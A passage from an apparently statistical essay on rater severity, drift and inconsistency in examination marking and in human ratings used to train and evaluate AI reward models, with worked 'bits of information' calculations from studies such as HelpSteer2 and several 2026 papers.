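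Changes also tend to be brief. Myford and Wolfe (2009), in *Monitoring Rater Performance Over Time*, analysed the 2002 scoring of an English literature examination that US students take for college credit. The data covered 101 raters and 28 check essays. Few raters drifted significantly in severity. Some of these became harsher and others more lenient, usually at a single check. Some raters became more or less accurate, and others changed how they used the categories of the scale. Monitoring only average severity could miss a change in scale use, because a rater who stops giving both the highest and the lowest scores may keep the same average.

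Clinical examinations allow a more controlled test, because examiners can watch the same recorded performance at different times. *Determining influence, interaction and causality of contrast and sequence effects* compared scores that examiners gave to identical videos early and late in a sequence of students. The late scores were 1.3 points lower, a difference of 6.2% or 0.35 standard deviations. Because the videos were identical, the change must have come from the examiners. The video scores did not support a contrast effect, in which a strong performance makes the next one look worse. In *The effect of differential rater function over time (DRIFT)* (2009), leaving out the first two stations of a clinical examination did not remove the drift, so examiners settling in probably did not fully explain it.

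Raters usually change more from one year to the next than within a single round of marking. Baird and colleagues studied geography and psychology examinations in England from 2009 to 2011 and found no evidence that markers drifted within a single year's marking. But markers' severity in one year correlated moderately with their severity in another for geography, and not significantly for psychology. *The longitudinal stability of rating characteristics in an EFL examination* (2020), which followed raters of a national English-language examination from 2002 to 2014, also found that individual raters were unstable and hard to predict from year to year.

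### Anchor items

An anchor item is one that already has an agreed score. In the examinations that Baird and colleagues studied, the process worked roughly as follows:

1. The chief examiner marked a set of answers before ordinary marking began.
2. The computer system mixed these answers into each marker's work without identifying them.
3. The programme compared each marker's marks with the agreed ones.

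The average difference estimates a marker's severity, and repeating the check shows whether that severity has changed. An analyst can subtract the estimate from the marker's other scores, or a supervisor can retrain or replace the marker.

Secrecy matters because knowing a score influences people. The same examinations had a second check, in which supervisors re-marked answers with the first marker's mark visible. An earlier study that Baird and colleagues cite found that supervisors disagreed less with markers when they could see the original marks, so checks of this kind probably overstate agreement.

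A programme needs many anchor items to correct accurately for severity. In the example with shares of 40, 10, 20 and 30, one anchor score contains 50 units of variance from taste and occasion, compared with 10 from severity. Averaging ten anchor scores reduces the 50 units to 5, so correcting with ten anchors leaves half of the severity variance. A rating then gives 0.39 bits about shared quality, compared with 0.37 with no correction and 0.42 with a perfect one. Fifty anchors would leave 1 unit.

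Anchors must also resemble ordinary items. Baird and colleagues noted that the pre-marked answers were few and not randomly chosen, so they were a poor basis for estimating the whole examination's reliability. If the chief examiner has an unusual view of what makes a good answer, anchors will pull every marker towards that view and create a shared error that doesn't show up in agreement figures.

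### Retraining

Supervisors can use anchors to identify which raters to retrain, but the evidence that retraining works is weak. In *On the same page*, family doctors who examined students received feedback on their marking. The study found no evidence that the feedback reduced differences in severity between examiners. The examiners judged their own severity poorly, and did so even less accurately after the feedback. The study could not fully separate severity from differences in student ability or case difficulty, so it may have missed a small benefit.

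Hoskens and Wilson (2001), in *Real-time feedback on rater drift in constructed-response items*, tracked raters through five periods of scoring on a Californian high-school examination. Team leaders received feedback and passed it on to the raters. The raters drifted towards the average severity, but the feedback may not have caused this, because the planned comparison to test its effect failed.

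Training can create differences between raters as well as remove them. Baird and colleagues cite research in which raters who trained together came to share a level of severity, even though experts had set the correct scores centrally. Agreement measured within such a group would overstate agreement across the whole programme. Baird and colleagues found little sign of this group effect in their own data, where nearly all training took place online.

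### Centring each rater's scores

Centring requires no agreed scores. An analyst subtracts each rater's average from that rater's scores and adds back the overall average. This removes lasting differences in severity, as long as each rater received a comparable set of items.

Centring removes real differences in quality if raters received different kinds of items. Suppose two equally strict raters score essays out of 10, and one averages 7 while the other averages 5 because the first received a stronger class. After centring, both classes average 6. Assigning items to raters at random prevents this, apart from chance differences. *Two methods for the practical analysis of rating data* (2003) proposes a design in which two raters, drawn at random from a list, score each performance independently. Random assignment also helps without centring, because severity then acts as noise and doesn't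 systematically favour one group of items.

Centring also needs enough scores per rater. A rater's average over n items reflects the quality of those items as well as severity, so subtracting it removes some signal. Under the example's shares, the squared correlation between a centred score and shared quality is

(40/90) × (1 − 1/n)

The corresponding figure for raw scores is 0.40. The two figures are equal at n = 10, so centring loses information if raters have scored fewer than ten items each. This could easily happen in crowdsourced projects, where some people rate only a handful of items. An analyst can reduce this loss by shrinking each rater's estimated severity towards the average, with more shrinkage for raters who have scored fewer items.

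A severity estimate can also become out of date. Harik, Clauser and colleagues (2009), in *An Examination of Rater Drift Within a Generalizability Theory Framework*, studied the long-term usefulness of such adjustments with ratings from four components of a US medical licensing examination. The answer depends on how strongly a rater's past severity correlates with the present one. If that correlation is ρ and the variance of severity stays the same, subtracting the old severity leaves

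remaining severity variance = 2(1 − ρ) × original severity variance

At ρ = 0.75 the adjustment removes half of the variance. At 0.5 it removes none, and below 0.5 it makes the scores worse. With ρ = 0, the 10 units of variance in the example become 20, and a rating gives 0.33 bits about shared quality, compared with 0.37 without the adjustment. The psychology markers' severities had no significant correlation between years, so last year's adjustments are a poor choice for them.

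### The many-facet Rasch model

When raters score different items, an analyst can use the items that some of them share to compare them. The usual tool is the many-facet Rasch model, which Linacre, Wright and Lunz (1990) presented as an extension of the Rasch model that includes judges as well as people and questions. In the version that Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish use, the probabilities of two neighbouring scores, k − 1 and k, are related by

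log[P(score k) / P(score k − 1)] = θ − δ − ρ − τ_k

Here θ is the quality of the item, δ is how hard it is to score well on the attribute, and ρ now stands for the rater's severity. The threshold τ_k measures how reluctant that rater is to move from k − 1 to k. If θ = 1 and δ and τ_k are 0, a rater with severity 0.5 has log-odds of 0.5 of choosing k over k − 1. When the score is one of these two, that rater chooses k 62% of the time, and a lenient rater with severity −0.5 chooses it 82% of the time.

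Software finds the parameter values that make the observed scores most probable. If a rater consistently gives lower scores than a colleague on essays they both scored, the software raises its estimates of that rater's severity and of the quality of the other essays the rater scored. The thresholds reflect how each rater uses the scale. A rater who overuses the middle has widely spaced thresholds, which Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish detect using their standard deviation.

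The model needs shared essays that connect all the raters. If one team scores only school A's essays and another team scores only school B's, a low average for school A could mean weak essays or strict raters, and no calculation can tell which. A chain of shared essays is enough, in which raters 1 and 2 both score some essays, raters 2 and 3 both score some others, and so on. If every rater scores every essay, the model's adjustment for severity doesn't change the ranking of the essays.

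Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish applied the model to scores that 15 raters had given to news article summaries, most of them written by AI systems. The adjustment changed the ranking of the systems. They fitted the model separately for each system, so the new ranking is valid only if the fits share a zero point.

*A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift* (Uto, 2022) extends the many-facet Rasch model to let rater severity change over time. Each rater has a separate severity for each day, modeled as likely to be close to the previous day's. Uto tested the model on 134 student essays that ten raters scored over four days, in a different random order for each rater. Five more raters distorted their scoring as instructed, for example by becoming stricter every day, and the model detected these distortions.

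Most of the ten ordinary raters barely changed in severity over the four days. One rater's estimated severity stayed between −0.72 and −0.68, while the least stable rater's ranged from −0.94 to −0.36. Lasting severity varied between raters roughly 15 times as much as each rater's severity varied from day to day. That ratio is probably somewhat too high, since the model smooths out daily changes, but it suggests that correcting for lasting severity removes most of the severity differences over a few days.

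Some changes in how raters score are hard to detect with these methods. Wolfe, Moulder and Myford, in *Detecting differential rater functioning over time (DRIFT)*, applied a Rasch analysis to simulated raters. It could identify raters whose use of the scale became more central or more extreme, particularly when the change was at least moderate. It was much worse at detecting the effects of practice and fatigue, which it found half the time only when they were very large.

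The basic model also can't correct for differences in taste, because it assumes that a strict rater is equally strict with every essay and treats a rater's liking or dislike of a particular essay as random error. Baird and colleagues found that the model fitted their examination data poorly, probably because markers, candidates and questions interacted in ways that it leaves out. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) lists other common assumptions, including that a score doesn't depend on the items a rater saw earlier. More flexible models relax some of these assumptions, but they estimate more values and so need more ratings. Averaging several raters' scores is the practical way to reduce the effect of one rater's taste on an essay's score.

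### Drift as noise and as bias

The number of bits lost to drift depends on whether an analyst can model the drift and on how the programme schedules its items. Suppose that 5 of the 30 units of occasion variance in the example come from daily shifts in each rater's severity, and that the programme assigns essays to raters and days at random.

| Adjustment | Bits about shared quality |
|---|---|
| None | 0.37 |
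| Remove each rater's lasting severity | 0.42 |
| Remove daily severity too, estimated from 50 essays per rater per day | 0.45 |
| Remove daily severity too, known exactly | 0.46 |

Leaving the drift uncorrected reduces the information in each rating by about 0.035 bits, because random scheduling turns the drift into a little more noise. Estimating the drift from 50 essays recovers a little over 60% of that loss. With only five essays per rater per day, however, subtracting the daily average would reduce the information to 0.34 bits, less than with no adjustment.

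Uto's simulations also suggest that fairly rough estimates of rater severity lose little information about essay quality. With two raters per essay, the average error in the estimated daily severities was 0.28 for the model that links neighbouring days and 0.40 for one that treats each day separately. The average error in estimated essay quality was 0.552 for the first model and 0.569 for the second. True quality had a standard deviation of 1, so under the normal model an essay's two ratings together give about 0.86 bits about its quality with the first model and 0.81 bits with the second.

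Drift is much more harmful when it affects the groups being compared differently. The drop of 0.35 standard deviations in the clinical examination would add only about 3% to the variance if half of the performances, chosen at random, came late. But if examiners saw all of one school's students first and all of another's last, two equally good schools would appear to differ by 0.35 standard deviations. With 500 ratings per school, that false difference would be more than five standard errors, and collecting more ratings would shrink the standard error without reducing the difference.

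A change of raters can do the same even if nobody's severity changes. In Zhang and Esposito's data, one reviewer worked alone until May, when a stricter one joined. By the last complete batch in August, the stricter reviewer was scoring 43% of the recordings, which lowered the raw average by 0.43 × 0.79, or 0.34 standard deviations. The AI agent had improved by about 0.48 standard deviations over the same three months, so the raw average rose by only 0.13. Over the whole study, the raw scores showed almost no trend, while the adjusted scores rose by about 0.10 standard deviations a month.

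That adjustment assumes a constant gap between the reviewers. Zhang and Esposito tested this by computing the gap separately for each of the nine batches that both reviewers scored. The gap varied from 0.53 to 0.90 standard deviations, more than chance would explain, but without a trend. They also found that the scores of the reviewer who had worked throughout rose by 0.12 a month, close to the adjusted figure.

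Neither check would reveal a change that both reviewers shared. If both had become more lenient at the same rate, the gap between them would have stayed the same and the agent would have appeared to improve. Overlap between raters, centring and the many-facet Rasch model can't solve this problem. A programme can detect shared drift by mixing old recordings into the new batches and having the reviewers score them again. The recordings don't change, so if their scores rise, the reviewers' standards have changed.

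## Consistency of the human ratings used to train reward models

AI developers seldom publish data on how much their raters differ, though examination boards publish a lot about differences between their markers. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of major papers on training models from human feedback, most of which did not report how closely their raters agreed. Published figures for ratings of AI responses range from almost no shared information per rating to more than 2 bits. Much of that variation depends on which responses people judged and which ratings the researchers kept.

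### Agreement in HelpSteer2

For the 2024 dataset *HelpSteer2*, Wang and colleagues reported rater agreement in unusual detail, calculating quadratic weighted kappa for all five attributes at three stages of the work.

| Attribute | Initial collection | After improvements | Final dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.465 (0.45 bits) | 0.706 (0.88 bits) | 0.791 (1.13 bits) |
| Correctness | 0.472 (0.46 bits) | 0.715 (0.91 bits) | 0.793 (1.14 bits) |
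| Coherence | 0.169 (0.13 bits) | 0.387 (0.35 bits) | 0.428 (0.40 bits) |
| Complexity | 0.293 (0.25 bits) | 0.416 (0.39 bits) | 0.427 (0.40 bits) |
| Verbosity | 0.342 (0.30 bits) | 0.536 (0.55 bits) | 0.548 (0.57 bits) |

The bits measure information about the quality that raters agree on. They come from the normal formula, with kappa used as the reliability of one rater's score. This is reasonable because quadratic weighted kappa is usually close to the absolute-agreement ICC.

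Raters seem to have judged all five attributes about equally well, although coherence's low kappa makes it look like the one they judged worst. The spread of the final scores implies that one rater's error had a standard deviation of roughly 0.5 to 0.7 points on every attribute. The exact value depends on whether the published spread describes single scores or averages. The scores had a standard deviation of only 0.65 for coherence, compared with 1.27 for helpfulness, and a smaller spread lowers kappa.

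### How filtering raised the figures

Agreement on helpfulness rose from 0.45 to 1.13 bits partly because the raters improved. Early on, the guidelines left some cases open, such as whether a coherence score should take earlier turns of the conversation into account, and Wang and colleagues settled these with the company that supplied the raters. The rest of the process selected ratings that agreed:

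1. Three people scored each response. If their helpfulness scores differed by more than 2 points, two more people scored it. The average of 3.41 raters per response implies that this happened about a fifth of the time.
2. The team kept the three sets of scores that agreed most.
3. The supplier reviewed every annotation at least twice and removed raters whom it did not trust or who consistently disagreed with others.
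4. The team dropped both responses to a prompt if the remaining helpfulness scores for either one still differed by more than 2 points. This removed about 10% of the responses.

In all, the process discarded about half of the annotations.

Selection of this kind can raise measured agreement even when the scores are random. Suppose two raters choose scores from 0 to 4 at random, so their kappa is 0. Discarding every response on which they differ by more than 2 points removes 24% of the responses and raises kappa to 0.50. The formula converts that to half a bit, although the scores carry no information about the responses.

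The last step in *HelpSteer2* shows the effect in real data. It removed some responses without changing any scores, and agreement on helpfulness rose from 0.88 to 1.13 bits. Agreement on correctness, which closely tracks helpfulness, rose by a similar amount, while agreement on the other three attributes rose by 0.05 bits or less. Some of the gain may be real, since the remaining responses are probably easier to judge, but measuring how much would require new raters to score the same responses.

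The safest estimate for one helpfulness score is therefore a range of 0.45 to 1.13 bits. An average of three scores would carry 0.93 bits at the lower reliability and 1.81 bits at the higher one.

### Agreement in other sets of ratings

In several studies from 2026, people scored AI responses to evaluate a model or check an automated judge. These ratings were not used to train reward models, but the task is much the same.

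Agreement was closest in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), in which nine people rated 300 responses and the average correlation between two people's ratings was 0.967. This converts to 2.46 bits, more than a five-point scale can carry, so the normal formula is a poor guide when agreement is this high. Such close agreement could mean that the responses ranged from plainly right to plainly wrong, or that the raters did not judge independently.

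*How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026) had people score AI-written interpretations for accuracy, nuance and coherence. The intraclass correlation (ICC) for a single rater was 0.492 to 0.545. This is the consistency form of the ICC, which ignores differences in how severely raters score overall.

Granqvist, Mercado and Genheden (2026), in *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery*, had five researchers in AI for chemistry score an assistant's answers to 30 questions on four dimensions, with three labels for each. Weighted kappa averaged 0.59 across pairs of raters when all the dimensions were pooled. Pooling inflates this figure because it counts agreement that one dimension generally scores higher than another. Fleiss's kappa, a version for more than two raters, was 0.63 for completeness but only 0.12 to 0.27 for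 the other three dimensions.

| Study | Single-rater coefficient | Bits about shared quality |
|---|---|---|
| *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* | 0.967 | 2.46 |
| Granqvist and colleagues, pooled dimensions | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* | 0.492 to 0.545 | 0.49 to 0.57 |
| Wang and colleagues, helpfulness before filtering | 0.465 | 0.45 |
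| Jafari and colleagues, eight factors | 0.087 to 0.295 | 0.07 to 0.25 |

The rows differ in subject, scale and coefficient, so the table can't rank the groups of raters by skill.

*Two Emojis of Difference* (2026) breaks down the variance in three people's ratings of emojis that AI models had chosen for sentences. Differences in how harshly the raters scored accounted for 29.1% of the variance, differences in taste about particular items accounted for 22.9%, and 32.6% was unexplained. Every rater scored every model, so harshness could not affect the models' ranking. But removing one rater could still change which model came first, and one model ranged from first place to last. The reliability of a model's average score was 0.336, which converts to 0.30 bits of information about how raters in general would rate that model.

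### Choices repeated after three days

Only repeated ratings by the same people can separate lasting differences of opinion from inconsistency, and such ratings are rare. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small retest. People compared two answers to a question they had once asked ChatGPT. One answer was written with access to personal information about them, and the other was written without it. They could rate either answer slightly or much better, or rate the two about the same. Ten of them returned three days later and judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

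They preferred the same answer both times in 51 of 75 pairs, or 68.0%. To convert this to bits, suppose that each choice matches the person's stable preference with probability p, and that errors on the two days are independent. The two choices agree if both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

If each choice is right 80% of the time and errors are independent, a person asked twice will choose the same answer with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, so the retest implies 80% accuracy per choice. If the two answers are equally likely to be the preferred one, a 20% error rate leaves 0.72 bits of uncertainty, so each choice provides 1 − 0.72 = 0.28 bits about the person's own preference.

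That calculation treats every pair as equally hard. At the other extreme, people might have had a firm preference in 36% of pairs and chosen at random in the rest. They would still repeat 68% of their choices (0.36 + 0.64/2), but a choice would carry 0.36 bits on average. Any other mix of easy and hard pairs gives a figure between 0.28 and 0.36.

Because the sample is small, the 95% interval for the agreement rate is wide, from about 57% to 78%, which corresponds to 0.10 to 0.44 bits under the equal-error assumption. This interval is still too narrow, because it treats the 75 choices as independent when they came from only ten people. The calculation also treats every mismatch as a reversal, although some people may have switched to "about the same".

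The same conversion applies when different people make the choices, but the bits then describe a preference they share. In *TaP* (2025), raters chose between responses from two models, or declared a tie, and agreed nearly 80% of the time, compared with 60% to 75% in earlier work. The conversion below ignores the ties.

| Choices | Agreement | Implied accuracy | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same person after three days, all pairs | 68.0% | 80% | 0.28 about own preference |
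| Same person, first choice "slightly better" | 58.6% | 71% | 0.13 about own preference |
| Same person, first choice "much better" | 73.9% | 85% | 0.38 about own preference |
| Different people, *TaP* | 80% | 89% | 0.49 about shared preference |
| Different people, earlier work | 60% to 75% | 72% to 85% | 0.15 to 0.40 about shared preference |

Different raters agreed with one another more often than individual raters agreed with their own earlier choices, but the two measurements used different pairs of answers. In the retest, one model had written both answers to each question, which may have made the choice harder.

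Strong preferences were more repeatable than slight ones, but with only 46 and 29 pairs, the difference could be due to chance. In response, the researchers tested their reward model only on "much better" choices, which left 291 of 673. If the rates in the table hold for the whole dataset, the 382 choices they excluded contained about 30% of the information.

### Graded ratings repeated within a session

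Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found much better repeatability in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*. They asked eight people to rate the similarity of pairs of AI responses on a five-point scale. Each person saw three of the pairs again with left and right swapped, which gave 24 repeats for each of three questions. No score moved by more than one point.

| Similarity in | Exact repeats | Bits about the rater's own judgement | Agreement between raters (Krippendorff's alpha) | Bits about shared judgement |
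|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall impression | 16 of 24 | 1.29 | 0.373 | 0.34 |
| Form | 18 of 24 | 1.50 | 0.606 | 0.67 |
| Meaning | 19 of 24 | 1.63 | 0.329 | 0.29 |

The figures for a rater's own judgement assume that the scores had a variance of 1, a plausible value for a five-point scale. When eight of 24 scores change by one point, the average squared change is 0.33. Each of the two ratings being compared contributes half of that, so the error variance is 0.17 and the reliability is 0.83.

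People repeated their own judgements of meaning most exactly but agreed with one another about them least. They seem to have had steady but different ideas of what makes two texts mean the same thing. But some may have remembered their answers, since a repeat could come as few as 12 items after the original. Rating similarity is also a different task from rating quality, and perhaps easier to do the same way twice.

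The chemists in the study by Granqvist and colleagues differed less from one another. They saw five questions twice and gave the same label both times in 82% of cases. The weighted kappa was 0.69, which means a rating carried 0.84 bits about the rater's own opinion, compared with 0.64 bits about the opinion the raters shared. If this kappa and the coefficient for agreement between raters are read as shares of variance, about 59% of the variance was shared quality, 10% was lasting differences between raters, and 31% was inconsistency. This split is rough because only five questions were repeated, but it suggests that clearer questions or more careful reading would have helped this group more than resolving differences of opinion.

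### Inconsistent scores in PRISM and PluriHarms

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, searched two existing datasets for cases in which one person had happened to rate very similar material more than once. PRISM contains people's scores for AI responses in conversations, and PluriHarms contains ratings from 0 to 100 of how harmful a prompt is. The researchers called a pair of scores inconsistent if the two differed by 15 points or more, which was true of 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%).

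The PRISM rate is hard to interpret. In a robustness check in the same paper, at the same similarity threshold, 24,138 of 43,933 pairs (55%) were inconsistent. This larger set probably includes different responses to the same prompt, which a consistent rater should often score differently. Even among the 136 pairs, only 65 involved identical responses, and the same model wrote both responses in only 44 of those 65.

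One person scored the same exchange, in which a user said "Hello" and the AI offered to help, 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues classified the 44 identical cases by their likely cause. They attributed 25 to non-attitudes, meaning that the person had no real opinion and gave a score because the task required one. They attributed another 14 to preferences that people construct on the spot, such as whether a neutral answer about Kanye West as a role model is balanced or evasive. Four looked like failures to read the response, and one looked like real ambivalence.

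These shares describe only inconsistent ratings. The analysis included the 44 cases because their scores differed by at least 15 points, so they can't be used to estimate how often people rate without an opinion. The researchers also classified cases partly by whether they could imagine a reason to care about the exchange, so it is unsurprising that all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and the like counted as non-attitudes.

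PluriHarms has no exact repeats, but three pairs of its prompts make the same request in different words. A rater's two scores for a pair differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. 89% of raters scored two harmless questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives within 15 points of each other. 58% did so for two requests to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and one rater scored those requests 100 and 0.

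Converting any of these rates to bits requires more data, such as how widely the scores are spread. With a typical error of 15 points, ratings carry a lot of information if scores are spread across the whole scale, but very little if most of them lie between 60 and 90.

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that filtering out inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict, harmful or not, for 18.6% of prompts. They measured consistency differently here, by comparing the variance of each rater's scores within a theme, such as self-harm, with the variance in random sets of that rater's scores. A person who gives four self-harm prompts 10, 40, 70 and 95 because some are more dangerous than others will look less consistent than one who gives all four 100, even if both would repeat every score exactly. This may partly explain why the "consistent" half of the raters gave harm scores 13 points higher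 on average.

In simulations with five raters per prompt, using only the more consistent half of the raters changed the verdict on 17 prompts, and using only the less consistent half changed it on 11. So the verdicts depend on who rates, but the 18.6% does not measure how many labels were noise. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would improve a reward model.

Proper retests would be cheap. The same paper suggests repeating 5% to 8% of each person's items, at least 20 items apart. Repeating 5% would add about $250 to a $5,000 project. The paper recommends 15 to 20 repeats per person, which is enough to spot someone who answers at random but not to measure one person's reliability well. With 20 repeats and an observed correlation of 0.7, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from 0.37 to 0.87, which corresponds to 0.34 to 1.48 bits. Pooling the repeats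 of many raters would give a much better estimate for the project as a whole.

### Drift during collection

Little or no published research measures how raters' standards change while they judge AI responses to train reward models for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) explains that outsiders can't easily measure this from public datasets. The datasets often have timestamps, but they don't reliably identify raters, and they usually omit how long each rater had been working and what they had already seen.

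Their own paper hypothesises that distressing material and poor working conditions could gradually change what raters prefer, for example towards responses that offer immediate emotional support. They have no direct evidence that this has happened, but they show why averaging would not remove a small change shared across raters. If strain affects 20% of choices and makes raters 15 percentage points more likely to prefer a certain style, overall preference for that style rises from 50% to 53%. A reward model that fits these choices exactly gives the style an extra 0.12 units of reward, however many choices the project collects.

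Studies of other labelling tasks suggest signs of declining consistency to check for in reward-model ratings. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), three people labelled the sentiment of texts in successive batches. The average run of identical labels grew from 1.4 or 1.5 labels to between 1.7 and 1.9, and agreement fell most steeply in the later batches. The researchers interpret the longer runs as labelling on autopilot, but runs would also lengthen if the later texts more often deserved the same label.

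In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two people marked which contrasting phrases in research papers they found annoying. On 80 hidden repeats, one person gave the same label 61 times and the other 67 times. One of them labelled 5.6% of the first batch "annoying" and 10.0% of the second, which that person labelled on a different day. The rate was steady within each batch. Because the items came in random order, the increase had little effect on comparisons between kinds of paper.

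Deliberate changes to guidelines can have the same effect as drift. *HelpSteer2* raters received clarifications during data collection, so two identical responses could have received different scores if one was rated before a clarification and the other after.

### Disagreement about values

Even careful raters can disagree. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) divides the sources of disagreement into the material, the task and the raters, and separates random variation from systematic variation that a model could learn. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examines 100 examples from each of two datasets, including *HelpSteer2*, in which raters had preferred different responses. Many of the disagreements were about style, format or whether the AI should have refused a request. Wang and colleagues allowed differences of up to 2 points in their final dataset partly because such differences can reflect individual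 preferences.

In a study by Jafari and colleagues, three certified psychiatrists scored 360 AI responses to invented mental health messages on eight factors, using five-point scales. Although they had detailed written criteria and a 90-minute session to practise and compare scores, their agreement was poor on every factor. It was lowest for boundaries and ethical disclaimers, which covers how clearly a response stated the AI's limitations. The ICC for that factor was 0.087, so one psychiatrist's score carried 0.07 bits of information about the view that psychiatrists share. With agreement this low, a project would need about 32 psychiatrists per response to obtain 1 bit.

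Interviews showed that the reason was a difference in how the psychiatrists judged boundaries. One gave high scores only if the response explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. Few responses did, so this psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 a score of 2. Another was satisfied if the response suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy, and gave scores that averaged 1.69 points higher. The strict psychiatrist applied a clear rule, but because 92% of the scores were identical, they could carry at most 0.55 bits each about anything, including that psychiatrist's own opinion.

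Krippendorff's alpha for this factor was −0.203, which Jafari and colleagues describe as disagreement worse than chance. Because alpha counts differences in raters' severity as error, the negative value doesn't mean that the psychiatrists ranked the responses in opposite orders.

Psychiatrists also disagreed more when the stakes were higher, with scores further apart for responses about hallucinations, suicide and self-harm than for responses about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. Jafari and colleagues conclude that the raters held different but defensible clinical philosophies, and that an average of their scores represents none of those philosophies.

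The interviews support this reading, but the psychiatrists did not score any response twice, so we can't tell how much of the disagreement was lasting opinion and how much was inconsistency. People can also give principled reasons for scores they would not repeat. Some of the disagreement looks fixable. The guidelines could have raters record whether a response says it comes from an AI, and all three psychiatrists could presumably agree on that. This would produce many more shared bits, but about a narrower question, and it would not settle whether a good response needs such a statement.

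Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish disagreement about what a term means from disagreement about values. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative and another to mean emotionally supportive. Both may be perfectly consistent and even share the same values, so a retest would not reveal the problem. Better instructions can resolve this kind of disagreement, but a real difference in values requires a decision about whose preferences the model should follow.

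Pooling ratings from raters with opposite preferences can destroy all the information in them. Suppose half of the responses have disclaimers, and half of the raters approve only those responses while the other half approve only the rest. If the project doesn't record who gave each rating, a rating carries 0 bits about the response. If it records the rater's group with each rating, the two together carry 1 bit.

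## Whether several attribute scores add information

A rater who scores a response from 0 to 4 on five attributes can choose among 3,125 profiles, so the scores can carry at most 5 × 2.32 = 11.6 bits. In practice they carry far less, mainly because raters are inconsistent and use the scales unevenly. In HelpSteer2, the information each attribute's score carries about the qualities raters agree on adds up to only 1.6 bits before filtering and 3.6 bits after. If errors on different attributes are independent, the five scores together can't carry more than these totals.

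Several attribute scores carry less information if the attributes overlap. Pollack and Ficks varied the six attributes of their sounds independently, which helped listeners transmit 7.2 bits. The attributes of a response do overlap, since a response with wrong facts is usually also unhelpful.

The value of a second attribute also depends on how the scores will be used. Some projects need the whole profile, for example to find responses that are correct but too long, while others need only each response's overall quality. A second score can add information about the profile but almost none about overall quality.

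### Two attributes and their sum

Suppose a rater scores two attributes, each with a reliability r of 0.5, so one score gives 0.50 bits about its own attribute. Overall quality is the sum of the two true scores. Let ρ be the correlation between the true scores and e the correlation between the errors. If both attributes have the same variances, then

variance of the summed true scores = 2(1 + ρ) × variance of one true score

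variance of the summed errors = 2(1 + e) × variance of one error

Dividing the first by the second gives the signal-to-noise ratio of the sum:

signal-to-noise ratio = s(1 + ρ) / (1 + e), where s = r/(1 − r)

As before, the information is ½ log2(1 + signal-to-noise ratio). With s = 1, ρ = 0.9 and independent errors, the ratio is 1.9, and the two scores together give 0.77 bits about overall quality, the sum of the two attributes. If the errors also correlate at 0.9, the ratio falls to 1.9/1.9 = 1, and the two scores give 0.50 bits. One score alone gives 0.46 bits about overall quality, so the second score adds 0.30 bits when the errors are independent and 0.04 bits when they are correlated.

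The ratio for the difference between the attributes is s(1 − ρ)/(1 − e). The sum and the difference are independent in this model, so adding their bits gives the information about the profile.

| Correlation of true scores (ρ) | Correlation of errors (e) | Bits about the sum | Bits about the difference | Bits about the profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.77 | 0.07 | 0.84 |
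| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.13 | 0.72 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

When the true scores on two attributes are correlated but the rating errors are not, the second score acts as another measurement of nearly the same thing. Shared errors undo this benefit, but they cancel out in the difference between the scores. A rater who is one point too generous on both attributes still gets the difference right, so the profile in the last row remains as informative as that of two unrelated attributes.

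For five attributes, the same reasoning gives a ratio of s(1 + 4ρ)/(1 + 4e). With ρ = 0.9 and independent errors, five scores from one rater give 1.24 bits about overall quality, almost as much as one score from each of five raters (1.29 bits). With e = 0.9, they give 0.50 bits, the same as a single score. Asking one person five questions can therefore substitute for hiring more raters only if that person makes different mistakes on each question.

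### Halo

Raters often make similar mistakes across questions because their overall impression affects the scores they give separate attributes. Edward Thorndike described this problem in 1920, and psychologists call it halo. A rater who likes a response's friendly tone might also score its facts and clarity too high.

In the last row of the table, halo is an error of similar size on both attributes. Halo is worse if a rater forms one impression and copies it into both boxes, because the two scores are then always equal and give no information about how the attributes differ.

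A high correlation between attributes doesn't prove that there is halo. In the model above, the scores that one rater gives to two attributes correlate at

rρ + (1 − r)e

With reliability r = 0.5, a correlation of 0.70 between a rater's scores for two attributes could mean that the true values correlate at ρ = 0.9 and the rater's errors at e = 0.5, or the reverse. The two scores give 0.72 bits about the profile in the first case and 1.71 in the second. Comparing different raters can separate the cases. If raters' errors are independent of each other, one rater's score for the first attribute correlates with another rater's score for the second at rρ, which is 0.45 in the first case and 0.25 in the second.

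In *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment*, Bannò, Knill and Gales (2026) studied 140 English essays, nearly all by Asian learners of the language. Raters scored each essay overall and then on ten attributes. The researchers kept the 12 most consistent of the 80 raters and combined their scores into a panel score for each attribute. For each essay, they picked one of the 12 at random and compared that rater's scores with the panel's. The figures below use the normal formula and give the bits of information about the panel's score for the attribute.

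| Attribute | Correlation with the rater's score for that attribute | Correlation with the rater's overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | 0.737 (0.57 bits) | 0.763 (0.63 bits) |
| Logicality | 0.723 (0.53 bits) | 0.762 (0.63 bits) |
| Willingness to communicate | 0.696 (0.48 bits) | 0.750 (0.60 bits) |

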